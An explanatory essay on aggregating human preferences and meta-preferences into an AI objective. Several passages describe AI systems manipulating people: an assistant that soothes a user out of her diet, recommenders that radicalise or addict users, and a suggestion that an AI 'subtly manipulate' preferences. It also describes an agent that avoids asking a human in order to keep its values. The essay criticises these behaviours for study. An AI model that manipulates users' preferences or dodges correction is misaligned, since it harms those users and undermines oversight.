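A designer who adds up Ann's and Ben's welfare has to decide how much to count their concern for each other. Ann may think that her love for Ben should count in full and that her envy of her sister should count for nothing. If the aim is to satisfy Ann's preferences, the designer can hardly ignore which of them she thinks matter. But her opinion is itself one of her preferences, and it isn't obvious why it should determine how much the others count.

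### Frankfurt's addict and Watson's question

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made higher-order desires central to the theory of free will in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He described an addict who wants to take a drug and also wants to refrain. The addict wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, which Frankfurt called a second-order volition. If the craving moves him anyway, it does so against his will, because he has identified himself with the desire to refrain.

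Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what the craving feels like, but does not want to take the drug. A system that treated the doctor's wish as a request to give the craving more weight would provide the drug against the doctor's wishes.

Suppose the addict's craving has strength 9, his desire to refrain has strength 4, and his second-order volition to act on the desire to refrain has strength 3. If we add the volition's strength to that of the desire to refrain, the craving still wins by 9 to 7. If the volition decides which of the other two desires counts, refraining wins, however strong the craving is. So a designer needs to know whether higher-order desires determine which other desires count or are only weighed alongside them.

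Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order volitions are just more desires, so including them adds desires to the conflict without giving any of them a special position. If the addict's second-order volition has authority because he wants it to prevail, that want is a third-order desire, and its authority needs explaining too. Frankfurt had seen that this series has no natural end, but he thought someone could stop it by committing himself decisively to one of his first-order desires, which would settle the matter at every higher level. Watson found this arbitrary because, if a decision can end the questioning at the second level, it is hard to see why it couldn't have done so at the first.

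Frankfurt later compared the person who stops reflecting to someone checking a calculation, who may reasonably stop once she is confident that checking again would give the same answer. That confidence is a good reason to stop checking a sum, because a sum has a right answer that checking helps to find, but it is a weaker reason to stop reflecting. A man brought up to be ashamed of dancing could be quite sure that more reflection would leave his shame in place, and we might still doubt that the shame should outrank his wish to dance.

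Watson's answer was that authority comes from what a person values, meaning what she judges worth doing, and has nothing to do with levels. A squash player who is losing badly may have an urge to hit his opponent with the racquet. He sees no value in doing it, and he doesn't need a desire about the urge to know that it shouldn't count. This avoids the regress, but a designer then has to tell a person's values apart from their urges when both show up as wants.

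### One utility function from many preferences

Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, tried to give higher-order preferences a definite role in a machine's objective. In 2019 he proposed a procedure for turning one person's preferences, at or around one moment, into a single utility function. He explained it in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), and had published a more mathematical version in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018). By "adequately" he means only that the result should not be disastrous by the person's current values, and that any strong value should strongly influence it unless other values strongly conflict with that value.

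Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons people make within small mental models. For example, someone going to the cinema would rather go with a friend than alone, and her model for this comparison contains the film, herself, the friend and little else. Armstrong takes preferences from such models rather than from behaviour because he had co-written a mathematical result showing that nobody can infer a person's preferences from her behaviour without making assumptions about how rational she is. He accepts that locating preferences in mental models is also an assumption, which the designers choose to make.

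People have only a few of these models in mind at any moment, so the system has to consider what they would think if asked. But a long conversation can create preferences that weren't there, so Armstrong counts only answers to short hypothetical questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. He also weights each partial preference by how strongly the person holds it compared with her others. He gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because people's concepts of plants may not fit conscious ones.

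The system then groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to cover every possible world. For example, a fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. It then puts these extended preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. Armstrong expects the addition to produce compromises without further help, because people's preferences are rarely exact opposites. An altruist with murderous tendencies, for instance, could compromise by doing charity work and playing violent video games.

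Choosing a common scale is hard because the range of outcomes it covers can change which preference wins. Suppose Leo can take a job with more pay or a job with more leisure, and each preference is scored from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best. Pay has weight 3 and leisure has weight 4. If these jobs are the only possible outcomes, each scores 1 on one preference and 0 on the other, so leisure wins by 4 to 3. If we add a distant future in which machines do all the work and people have ten times as much leisure, the leisure job scores only 0.1 for leisure, and pay wins by 3 to 0.4, although neither job has changed. Armstrong instead proposes looking for mental models in which the person already trades pay against leisure, and using that person's own exchange rate. This would help Leo if he has one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility functions neglect the possibility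 that some human values are incommensurable, in which case there may be no exchange rate to find.

Armstrong treats preferences about the kind of person one is as more fragile, and by default combines them differently. Suppose someone wants to be an honest and brave friend. One life scores 9 for honesty and 1 for courage, and another scores 5 and 4. Adding the scores favours the first life by 10 to 9. Armstrong's default is closer to judging each life by its lowest score, which favours the second by 4 to 1. The aim is to keep the person from losing too much of anything that makes her who she is.

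### What a meta-preference does to the weights

In Armstrong's proposal, a meta-preference raises or lowers the weights of other preferences. Suppose a man wants a slice of cake with weight 5 and wants to be thin with weight 4. He also thinks, with weight 2, that his long-term wants should count for more. This raises the weight of being thin to 6, so he should skip the cake. If he held the meta-preference with weight 0.5, the weight of being thin would rise only to 4.5, and he should eat the cake.

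Armstrong says that a weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. This is close to Watson's view that higher-order desires simply compete with other desires. In the cake example, the meta-preference has the same effect as an extra desire to be thin, with weight 2. The 2018 version does treat meta-preferences differently in one way, because they can cancel another preference but can't reverse it. Armstrong distinguishes wanting to be thin, wanting to be fat, and not wanting to care about one's weight. Suppose the wish to be thin has weight 50 and the wish not to care has weight 60. Simple subtraction would give −10, a wish to be fat, which the man doesn't have, so Armstrong stops the weight at 0.

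One commenter on the proposal objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That seems sensible, but someone other than the person has to decide whether their meta-preferences are terrible.

Some meta-preferences are about the procedure itself. A philosopher may want higher-order preferences to count for more than usual, or want simple principles to get extra weight. In Armstrong's proposal, the system combines these views using the default method, then uses the result to change how it combines everything else. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a reply to the proposal, describes this as working from the top level down and updating the procedure after each level. The default is meant to guarantee that the process finishes. The system also needs a starting method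 to determine how much a person's rejection of the default counts, so it uses the default even on her, though this may seem unfair.

A more elegant approach than Armstrong's would require a set of preferences and meta-preferences that fully endorse each other. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he is wary of this because such a set may be very far from where the person started. For example, someone with no preferences is perfectly consistent.

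### The rule that each meta-preference looks down

An AI can work from the top down only if the preferences are ordered. Like Zinke's hierarchy, Armstrong's rule lets a meta-preference refer only to preferences below it, so no preference can refer to itself, either directly or through a circle of other preferences. The system can then settle the highest preferences first, since no other preference can change their weight, and use them to adjust the next ones down.

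The Polish logician Alfred Tarski dealt with the liar paradox in a similar way in the 1930s. In his hierarchy, a language's sentences can be described as true or false only in a language above it. "This sentence is false" would have to belong to a language above its own, so nobody can form it. Tarski could decide what his formal languages contained, but Armstrong has to start with whatever people actually want. If a woman wants all of her preferences, including this one, to count for less when she is tired, the rule doesn't stop her wanting it. The 2018 version keeps such a preference but sets its effect on itself to zero, so when she is tired the system gives less weight to her other preferences but not to this one.

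In 1975, Saul Kripke raised a difficulty for Tarski's hierarchy that carries over to preferences. Suppose John Dean says that everything Richard Nixon has said about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. The hierarchy would require each statement to be on a higher level than the other. But if Dean has also said something true about Watergate, Nixon's statement is false and there is no paradox. Whether two statements create a paradox can depend on facts that neither speaker knows.

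The same can happen with meta-preferences. In this report's own example, Nia wants the preferences she picked up from her mother to count for less, and she also wants the preferences she formed in anger to count for less. Neither wish refers to the other. But suppose she formed the first wish in anger and picked up the second from her mother. Then each wish lowers the weight of the other and neither ranks above the other, though Nia may not know this.

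Armstrong's 2018 method handles circles by listing all of the person's values in some order, letting each one adjust only those after it, repeating this for every possible order, and averaging the results. Suppose both of Nia's wishes have weight 1 and each subtracts its full weight from the other. Whichever comes first keeps its weight of 1 and reduces the other to 0, so each averages 0.5. This is reasonable because any two weights that add up to 1 would have been consistent, and nothing else favours either wish.

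But suppose that the wish about her mother has weight 3 and the wish about anger has weight 2:

| Order | Wish about her mother | Wish about anger |
|---|---|---|
| Mother first | 3 | 0 |
| Anger first | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

The averages conflict with what Nia wants. If the wish about her mother has weight 2, it should reduce the weight of the wish about anger to 0, but the average leaves it at 1. The only consistent weights are 3 and 0. The method produces these in one of the two orders, but then loses them by averaging.

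Averaging also weakens meta-preferences that aren't part of any circle. Suppose a wish for bacon has weight 4, and a wish that short-term pleasures count for less has weight 2. The wish for bacon should then have weight 2. But in half of the orders it comes first and keeps its weight of 4, so its average weight is 3. The 2019 rule avoids this by ranking the meta-preference above the wish for bacon, but then it gives a system no way to handle Nia's case.

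### Preferences that change their own weight

Armstrong does not settle how to handle some preferences that refer to themselves. One is the preference that all simple meta-preferences should count for less, which undermines itself because it is a simple meta-preference. A wish for complex values also undermines itself, since the wish is simple. A wish for a simple moral system reinforces itself, because it favours preferences like itself.

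The following toy example is this report's own. Petra has a simple preference for always telling the truth, with weight 4, and a complicated preference about when white lies are kind, with weight 1. She also thinks, with a starting weight of 1, that every simple preference, including this one, should lose a fraction of its weight equal to the weight of this one. If *w* is the weight that her view about simplicity ends up with, truth-telling gets 4(1 − *w*), and the view itself gets

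*w* = 1 × (1 − *w*) = 1 − *w*.

| Method | Weight of her view about simplicity | Weight of truth-telling | Which prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore what the view implies about itself, as the ordering rule does | 1 | 0 | white lies, by 1 to 0 |
| Solve the equation | 0.5 | 2 | truth-telling, by 2 to 1 |
| Start at 1 and keep updating | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 4, 0, 4, … | alternates |

Petra's view has one consistent weight, 0.5, at which it halves the weight of every simple preference, including itself. The ordering rule reaches a different answer by leaving out the words "including this one", which Petra meant, and she tells white lies as a result. Repeated updating misses the consistent weight because each correction overshoots, which is also why it failed to find Sam's welfare.

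A commenter on *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* suggested copying each value at endless levels, with each level judging only the one below, and taking the limit. For Petra's view, the answer alternates between odd and even levels, as in the last row of the table, so it never settles. The commenter thought that a failure to settle might be a useful sign of contradiction. It would be a warning, but Petra's view isn't contradictory, since 0.5 fits it exactly.

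Suppose Petra thinks that simple preferences should *gain* weight in the same proportion. The weight of her view would then have to satisfy *w* = 1 + *w*, which has no solution. The weight starts at 1, and each update adds 1 to it. If the system limits weights to 100, the top of the scale in Armstrong's 2018 version, the weight reaches 100 after 99 updates and stays there. A mild opinion has then become the strongest preference Petra could have, at a limit the programmer chose. Weaker versions of her view do have solutions. If simple preferences gain only half as much, *w* = 1 + *w*/2, so *w* = 2, and if they gain nine tenths as much, *w* = 10.

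Armstrong says that meta-preferences could have more control over their own weighting if someone found a method that always reaches an answer and doesn't artificially boost preferences through feedback. Solving the equation meets both conditions when Petra wants simple preferences to count for less. When she wants them to count for more, it either finds no answer or boosts her view through feedback, doubling it in the mildest of these cases. A designer might use the equation for preferences that lower their own weight and the ordering rule for those that raise it. This would be biased against preferences that raise their own weight, but most people would probably accept that, much as we don't let job candidates write their own references.

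Preferences about the finished utility function are harder to handle. Armstrong allows the preference that simple principles get extra weight, because the system can act on it while combining preferences, but not the preference that the final result be simple. Some people would rather the result be pure total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the total welfare of everyone who ever lives) than a mixture that is 99.99% total utilitarian. A weighted sum will almost never produce the pure version, because their other preferences also have some weight.

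Another such preference is to agree with whatever the system concludes. Suppose a man will eventually give some value a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal chances. The system sets the weight at the average, 5, so he will disagree with it either way. If he also wants to agree with it, the system has a reason to steer him towards 5, which he would never have reached by himself.

### Contradictions and people who say no

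Armstrong thinks that formally self-contradictory preferences, like Cara's want that this very want go unmet, can be resolved with some version of "logical uncertainty", the practice of assigning probabilities to logical claims that one can't yet settle. For example, if Cara's want had strength 5 and the system gave a probability of 0.5 to its being met, the system could count it as worth 2.5. This gives a usable number, but it is a strange use of probability because there is no hidden fact about Cara for the system to be uncertain about. In the interview, Armstrong conceded that a utility function referring to the person's own preferences may be inconsistent, and hoped that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, would clarify the matter.

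He worries more about an ordinary reaction, which is that many people will reject a machine's claim about what they really want because it comes from a machine. The 2018 post discusses this under the heading "You're not the boss of me!" and treats the objection as itself one of the person's values, namely that the system has computed their values incorrectly. If the system includes this value and changes its answer, the person objects to the new answer too.

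Armstrong first thought that a person's objections to the results might not matter much. If she will object equally to every result, her objection doesn't favour any of them, and the system can ignore it. If she objects to some more than others, the system can subtract the strength of her objection from each result's score. Suppose one result satisfies her other preferences to degree 90 but provokes resentment of 30, while another satisfies them to degree 80 and provokes resentment of 5. The second is better, with a net score of 75 against 60. This works if she resents particular results, but less well if she resents having her preferences calculated at all. She would then resent every result equally, and the system could avoid this only by not running the procedure, which isn't one of the options it compares.

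In 2019 he added that people may be objecting to how the system imposed the result, not to the result itself. He suggested letting the person help build it by seeing a first version and helping to refine it. This seems the most promising of his answers, and it fits his view that we construct the utility function and so have some latitude about where it ends up. But he also suggested that, if we were confident the result was fairly safe, we might want the AI to "subtly manipulate the human's preferences towards it".

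A reader asked why anyone would want that. Armstrong answered that human preferences are inconsistent, and that if a machine told people what they truly prefer, they would probably insist on something subtly different. The reader asked whether the manipulation was meant to compensate for this urge to rebel, and suggested letting people act on it and change the result if they want to, since they may learn that being capricious with their AI works against them. The reader added that people who found out about the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more.

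The reader seems right. As with the injection that makes people glad of their addiction, approval that the system produced is no evidence in its favour. Armstrong's safeguard requires that we already be confident in the result, but her objections are one of the few ways we could learn that it was wrong. He also points out elsewhere in the proposal that defining "manipulation" may require a simplified version of the person's utility function. If so, when she rejects the system's account of what she wants, the system would use that same account to judge whether it may override her.

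### Situations the person has never been in

Many meta-preferences are conditional. Armstrong's *Conditional meta-preferences* (2019) gives the example of someone who wants to accept a philosophical position if she hears a very convincing argument for it. Another person might want to believe something despite strong evidence against it, but to drop it if most of his friends do. Because the resulting preferences depend on future events, a system that can choose the events can choose the preferences. Armstrong accepts conditional meta-preferences only when a short stream of information would meet the condition. Otherwise, he notes, a wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing would let in everything that the use of short hypothetical questions was meant to exclude. Such a wish might cancel itself, though, because many incompatible theories can be made to sound convincing.

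Armstrong also considers a rich person who says that if she were poor, she would put saving before spending. In fact, if she were poor, she would put spending first. Her present opinion is sincere but will turn out wrong, and following it could leave her railing against her past self. The opinion she would have if she were poor is one that she doesn't hold now and may never hold. It would also depend on whether she lost her money through illness, drink or a bad investment, and a system that could arrange her ruin could influence the answer. (If she says that she would ask her accountant how poor people should save, the system can ignore this, because it rests on a mistake about what being poor is like.)

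A meta-preference may partly solve this. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* suggests a preference for being able to follow one's different tastes at different times. This would let a man have apples today and oranges tomorrow, even if he wrongly expects to want apples again. It works well for fruit but less well for the rich woman, because she may think that her poorer self would be making a mistake.

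Armstrong hopes that a good procedure would reach an acceptable result whichever judgement it used. Where it wouldn't, he suggests avoiding the situation. He gave the Future of Life Institute the example of a race of people bred to want very strongly to be slaves, although they don't enjoy it. We usually object to slavery because it involves coercion, and we usually expect people to enjoy what they strongly want, so our ordinary judgements conflict here. His suggestion still allows some strange futures, such as the world of *Star Trek*, which has spaceships but shares our moral categories.

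He later worked on this part of the problem directly. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he describes "model splintering", which happens when the concepts used to define a goal break down. When physicists gave up the ether, a substance they had used to explain light, they had to carry their old results over into a new framework. Armstrong wants AI systems to do the same with goals. This could help when a preference about slavery or natural food no longer has a clear meaning. It would not help Petra, because her concepts have not broken down.

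### Revising a ranking without weights

Armstrong's method needs a weight for every preference. In *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner (2021) show how a higher-order preference could change a person's ranking without weights. They adapt AGM, a standard theory of how to revise beliefs, to preferences. They assume the person has an initial ranking and then receives a preference she has to accept, such as a moral commitment or one of Frankfurt's second-order volitions. The task is to fit it in while giving up as little of the initial ranking as possible.

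Suppose Ann would rather spend her evenings on her phone than watching television, and would rather watch television than read. Her second-order preference is to prefer reading to her phone. Adding that preference for reading to her ranking would create a circle, so she would have to stop preferring her phone to television, television to reading, or both.

Haret and Wallner decide which old comparisons to keep by ranking the comparisons, an idea they take from the economist Amartya Sen. Their method starts with the new preference and everything in the old ranking that doesn't conflict with it. It then adds back the disputed comparisons, highest-ranked first, skipping any that would make the ranking circular.

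| The comparison that ranks higher | Ann's revised ranking |
|---|---|
| phone over television | reading, phone, television, ironing |
| television over reading | television, reading, phone, ironing |
| neither | reading above phone, and both above ironing; television above ironing but otherwise unranked |

They also prove that any revision method that meets certain seemingly reasonable conditions behaves as if it followed a ranking of this kind. So if we know how Ann changed her mind in several cases, we can work out which of her comparisons she holds most firmly.

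This result is useful to a designer who has rankings but no trustworthy measure of how strong the preferences are. It doesn't answer Watson, because the authority of the new preference is an assumption of the model. The new preference also can't be about its own authority, since the model contains only comparisons between things like reading and television. If two disputed comparisons tie, the revised ranking has gaps, but the method requires a starting ranking without gaps. A system that had revised Ann's ranking once might therefore be unable to apply her next second-order preference until someone decided where television belongs in the ranking.

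## Machines that can change the preferences they are scored by

The methods for weighing and revising preferences all start from preferences a person already has. But a system that deals with someone every day also affects what she will want next, so it can raise its score by changing her preferences, as Zinke's preference adjustment machine does.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. So far this is the problem Ulysses gave his crew, since the assistant has to disobey either her earlier request or her later one.

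But suppose the designers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than continually encouraging them to eat well. So it soothes Alice, and she goes back to eating badly and is genuinely satisfied. She would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request. Here the assistant itself, rather than an outside influence like the Sirens in Ulysses's case, changed what she wanted, and its objective rewarded it for doing so.

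### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a single, unchanging reward function that assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

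Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of reward functions, one for each possible state of the person's mind. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. A state of mind, written θ, includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule now gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind together, so a single action can change both.

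A policy is *optimal with respect to θ* if it maximises the expected total of the rewards that someone in state of mind θ would assign. This total covers every step, including those when the person is in a different state of mind. For example, on the day of her request, Alice has a view about what the assistant should do in a year, when she may no longer care about her health.

A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every state of mind the person could reach, as in the career choice of Bykvist's philosopher. The ambiguity arises even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers know every reward function exactly and know how each action changes the person's state of mind.

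### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state of mind. These are his rewards for each step:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state of mind | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

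The policy that best satisfies natural Bob's preferences is never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the best policy by converted Bob's preferences is always to show them, even if he stops being one. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

A designer could avoid choosing between the two by using the *real-time* objective, which scores each step according to the preferences Bob has at that step. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because natural Bob judges it, and each later one scores 100. Over *h* steps, always showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100(*h* − 1), while doing nothing scores 10*h*. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but showing the theories scores higher over three (100 against 30), and the gap widens by 90 with every further step.

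The answer depends heavily on which Bob does the scoring. With a horizon of three steps and Bob starting in his natural state of mind, the totals are:

| Preferences that score every step | Always show them | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at the time | 100 | 30 |
| Those Bob has at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Those Bob has at the end | 300 | 30 |

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks are close to the case in the first row, because each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment.

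If natural Bob may lower his rating of −100 to get the result he wants, converted Bob may raise his own ratings for the same reason. Natural Bob might dread becoming a conspiracy theorist enough to outweigh everything that follows, which, with a horizon of ten steps, would mean rating the first step below −800. Converted Bob could then rate each conspiracy theory at 200, natural Bob would have to go below −1,700, and so on without end. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, in which people misreport their preferences to affect the outcome.

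The real-time objective can give a higher score to influencing a person even if she opposes it both before and after she is influenced. Suppose that in her original state of mind she gives 5 to each step at which the system leaves her alone and 0 to each step at which it influences her. Once influenced, she gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. She prefers to be left alone in both states of mind, so the case is not normatively ambiguous. But over three steps, leaving her alone throughout scores 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

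This is the conflict between Bykvist's two principles, spread over time. A defender of the real-time objective can reply that 20 is better than 5, so the influence does make her life better. But Carroll and colleagues think that when all of a person's selves agree, the system should respect their judgement. The reply also works only if both sets of numbers are on a common scale, and the person may only have become more generous with her ratings.

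### Keeping the preferences it started with

Always scoring the system by the person's initial preferences seems to remove the problem, because the system then gains nothing by making later preferences easier to satisfy. Designers may use something close to this objective when they learn a reward function from someone's feedback and then train a system to maximise it over a long interaction.

It works for Bob if he starts in his natural state of mind. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers ask him, the system will show him conspiracy theories for as long as it runs. If he recovers, it will convert him again, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again every month may not help, because the system will have kept him in a state of mind in which he approves of what it is doing.

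Even scoring a system by a person's initial preferences can give it a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a man who had wanted to be a poet. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and it wouldn't make him happy. If his AI assistant motivates him, he will become a poet and come to hate it. The assistant should still push him to become a poet and keep him writing poetry if it is scored by his initial preferences.

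Once he is a poet, Derek gives each step of that life −10. If he would have given it 10 in his ambitious state of mind, then after twenty steps the system has earned 200 by the preferences it uses, while Derek would score the same period at −200. Carroll and colleagues point out that Derek's score can be arbitrarily low, because the objective doesn't depend on it.

In another example from the same paper, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. This fully satisfies his initial preferences. But he now wants three and worries about dehydration, and he rates his situation at −5, compared with −1 before the assistant helped.

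Alice's assistant would at least keep to her diet under this objective. But it would still do so if she changed her mind for a good reason, such as her doctor telling her that the diet was making her worse.

### How far ahead the system looks

In Bob's case, influence is worthwhile only when the horizon is longer than two steps, which suggests using systems that don't look far ahead. To study this, Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it makes the person's state of mind develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. This definition includes side effects, so a system can have an influence incentive even if changing the person isn't what produces the reward.

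They prove that looking far enough ahead makes influence optimal in a simple class of problems. A problem belongs to this class if it meets these conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and nothing happens by chance.
- The person has exactly two possible states of mind, and starts in the first.
- She moves to the second only if the system takes a particular action in a state of the world that it can reach.
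- She can never move back.

After the change, some policy may earn a higher long-run average of real-time reward per step than any policy can earn without ever causing the change. If the difference is more than some positive amount ε, then at a sufficiently long horizon every policy that is optimal under the real-time objective causes the change. This is because reaching and making the change loses a fixed amount of reward, while the advantage afterwards grows roughly as ε times the number of steps.

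Bob's case isn't strictly covered, because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose natural Bob gave the first conspiracy theory −10,000 instead of −100. Showing them would then score −10,000 + 100(*h* − 1) against 10*h* for doing nothing, so the influence would pay from the 113th step. A strong objection from the person's present self delays the incentive without removing it. (The theorem also needs the two selves' rewards to be on a common scale, since it subtracts one average from the other.)

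A short horizon also has problems. Clickbait gets a high reward at first, but it disillusions the user, who then gives lower rewards to everything the system recommends. A system that maximizes only the immediate reward will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon accounts for the later drop in reward and avoids it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might let a recommender discover ways of making people addicted that take many steps to work.

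It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender chooses each video by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session. It considers only one choice at a time, but its prediction depends on which videos it will recommend afterwards. If its designers keep retraining it on data from its latest version, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will come to behave like a system that plans the whole session. Carroll and colleagues prove this under idealised conditions and note that real recommenders are messier.

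### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a better formula could tell good influence from bad. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired.

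These numbers are the same as Bob's, so any formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, even though many people will think the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone. The model does seem to leave out something important, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false. But the designer then has to decide which extra facts matter and how much, and learning people's rewards more accurately won't settle this.

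Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table below, *r*(θ, *t*) is the reward that someone in state of mind θ gives to step *t*, and Σ means the expected total over all steps. The person's state of mind is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step *t* and θₕ at the end. *p*ₜ(θ) is the probability that her state of mind at step *t* would be θ if the system did nothing.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Whose preferences count | Where it fails |
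|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ *r*(θₜ, *t*) | the person's at each step | converts Bob at any horizon above two |
| Final | Σ *r*(θₕ, *t*) | the person's at the end | converts Bob even at a horizon of one |
| Initial | Σ *r*(θ₀, *t*) | the person's at the start | makes Derek a poet; keeps a converted Bob converted |
| Natural shifts | Σ of *p*ₜ(θ) × *r*(θ, *t*), over all θ and *t* | those she would have had without the system | makes Derek a poet; serves clickbait |
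| Constrained real-time | Σ *r*(θₜ, *t*), using only policies that leave her state of mind to develop as it would have without the system | the person's at each step | can never nudge Diana |
| Myopic | *r*(θₜ, *t*), one step at a time | the person's now | serves clickbait |
| Privileged | Σ *r*(θ\*, *t*) | those of one state of mind, θ\*, that the designer picks | makes Derek a poet if θ\* is his ambitious state |
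| ParetoUD | no single total; explained below | those of every state of mind she could reach | does nothing for Diana |

The final objective is appealing because people often understand their lives better in retrospect. But it gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because the preferences they had beforehand don't count. In Derek's case the optimal policy is to encourage him to write until the last step and then stop. Stopping presumably lets his old ambition return in time for all those years of poetry to score highly. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective, because people compare answers after reading them, when the answers may already have influenced their judgement.

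The natural-shifts objective accounts for how people's preferences would change without the assistant. If Alice would have relaxed about her diet anyway, the assistant gradually comes to use her more relaxed preferences. It can still influence her if the preferences she would have had without it favour that influence. Derek would have stayed ambitious without an assistant, so under this objective the assistant pushes him into poetry, just as it does under the initial one.

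The constrained objective forbids all influence, including good influence. It also depends on what counts as doing nothing. A news feed has to show something, and in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. If the default were clickbait, the user would naturally become disillusioned, and the constraint would require the system to disillusion him.

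ParetoUD is short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. Among these policies, the system picks one it can't improve by the standards of one state of mind without making it worse by the standards of another.

Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and will come to prefer whichever career the AI encourages. Stuck Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore permits the AI to encourage either career, but doesn't determine which. It doesn't need a common scale because it never compares one self's rewards with another's. It is also the only one of the eight objectives that never leaves any reachable self worse off than inaction would.

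The drawback is that every reachable self has a veto, including selves the system never brings about. Natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, which is what we want, but tired Diana also vetoes the nudge. Suppose Alice would give her diet 5, but a skilled manipulator could turn her into someone who would give it −5. The objective forbids an assistant with that skill from helping her with the diet, even if it never uses the skill, but would let a less skilled assistant help. So as a system becomes more capable of changing people, this objective tends to permit it to do less for them. That may be a reasonable precaution, but a company would find such a system hard to sell.

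### Putting the state of mind into the state of the world

A natural objection is that this doesn't need a new model, because an ordinary Markov decision process can already handle it. Bob's state of mind is a fact about the world, so we could include it in the world's state. One fixed reward function could then assign one value to showing a conspiracy theory when Bob is in his natural state of mind and another when he isn't.

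Carroll and colleagues prove that for any objective in their model, there is an ordinary Markov decision process with the same optimal policies. In this process, the state contains the whole history of the interaction, and the reward is zero until the end, when it equals the total that the objective assigns to that history.

But the construction needs the objective as an input. Consider the step at which Bob changes. He gives that step −100 before the change and would give it 100 afterwards, but the reward function can assign it only one number. If we enter −100 because that is how he feels at the time, we have chosen the real-time objective, with all its problems. If we enter anything else, we have chosen another objective. Adding Bob's state of mind to the world lets the system distinguish Bob before the change from Bob after it, but doesn't determine whose evaluation to use. The new notation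 makes it easy to choose one without noticing.

### An agent indifferent to changes in its values

If every choice of preferences gives a system some reason to influence people, perhaps we can cancel that reason directly. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that learns its values from people while acting on the values it already has, so it may interfere with what it learns.

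He illustrates this with an agent that is unsure whether it should value cake or death and gives each a probability of 0.5. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask a person which is right before acting. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it expects to be worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will do whatever the person says.

- A badly designed agent judges its future actions by its present values. It expects asking to lead to one cake or three deaths with equal chances, and counts each at half its value, for a total of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. So it doesn't ask.
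- A better agent judges each future action by the values it will have then. Asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.
- Suppose the better agent works out beforehand that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth only 1, so it avoids asking and causes three deaths.

Armstrong's remedy for the last case is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, its present probability that a value is correct must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. If it knows the person will say "cake", it must already value only cake, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

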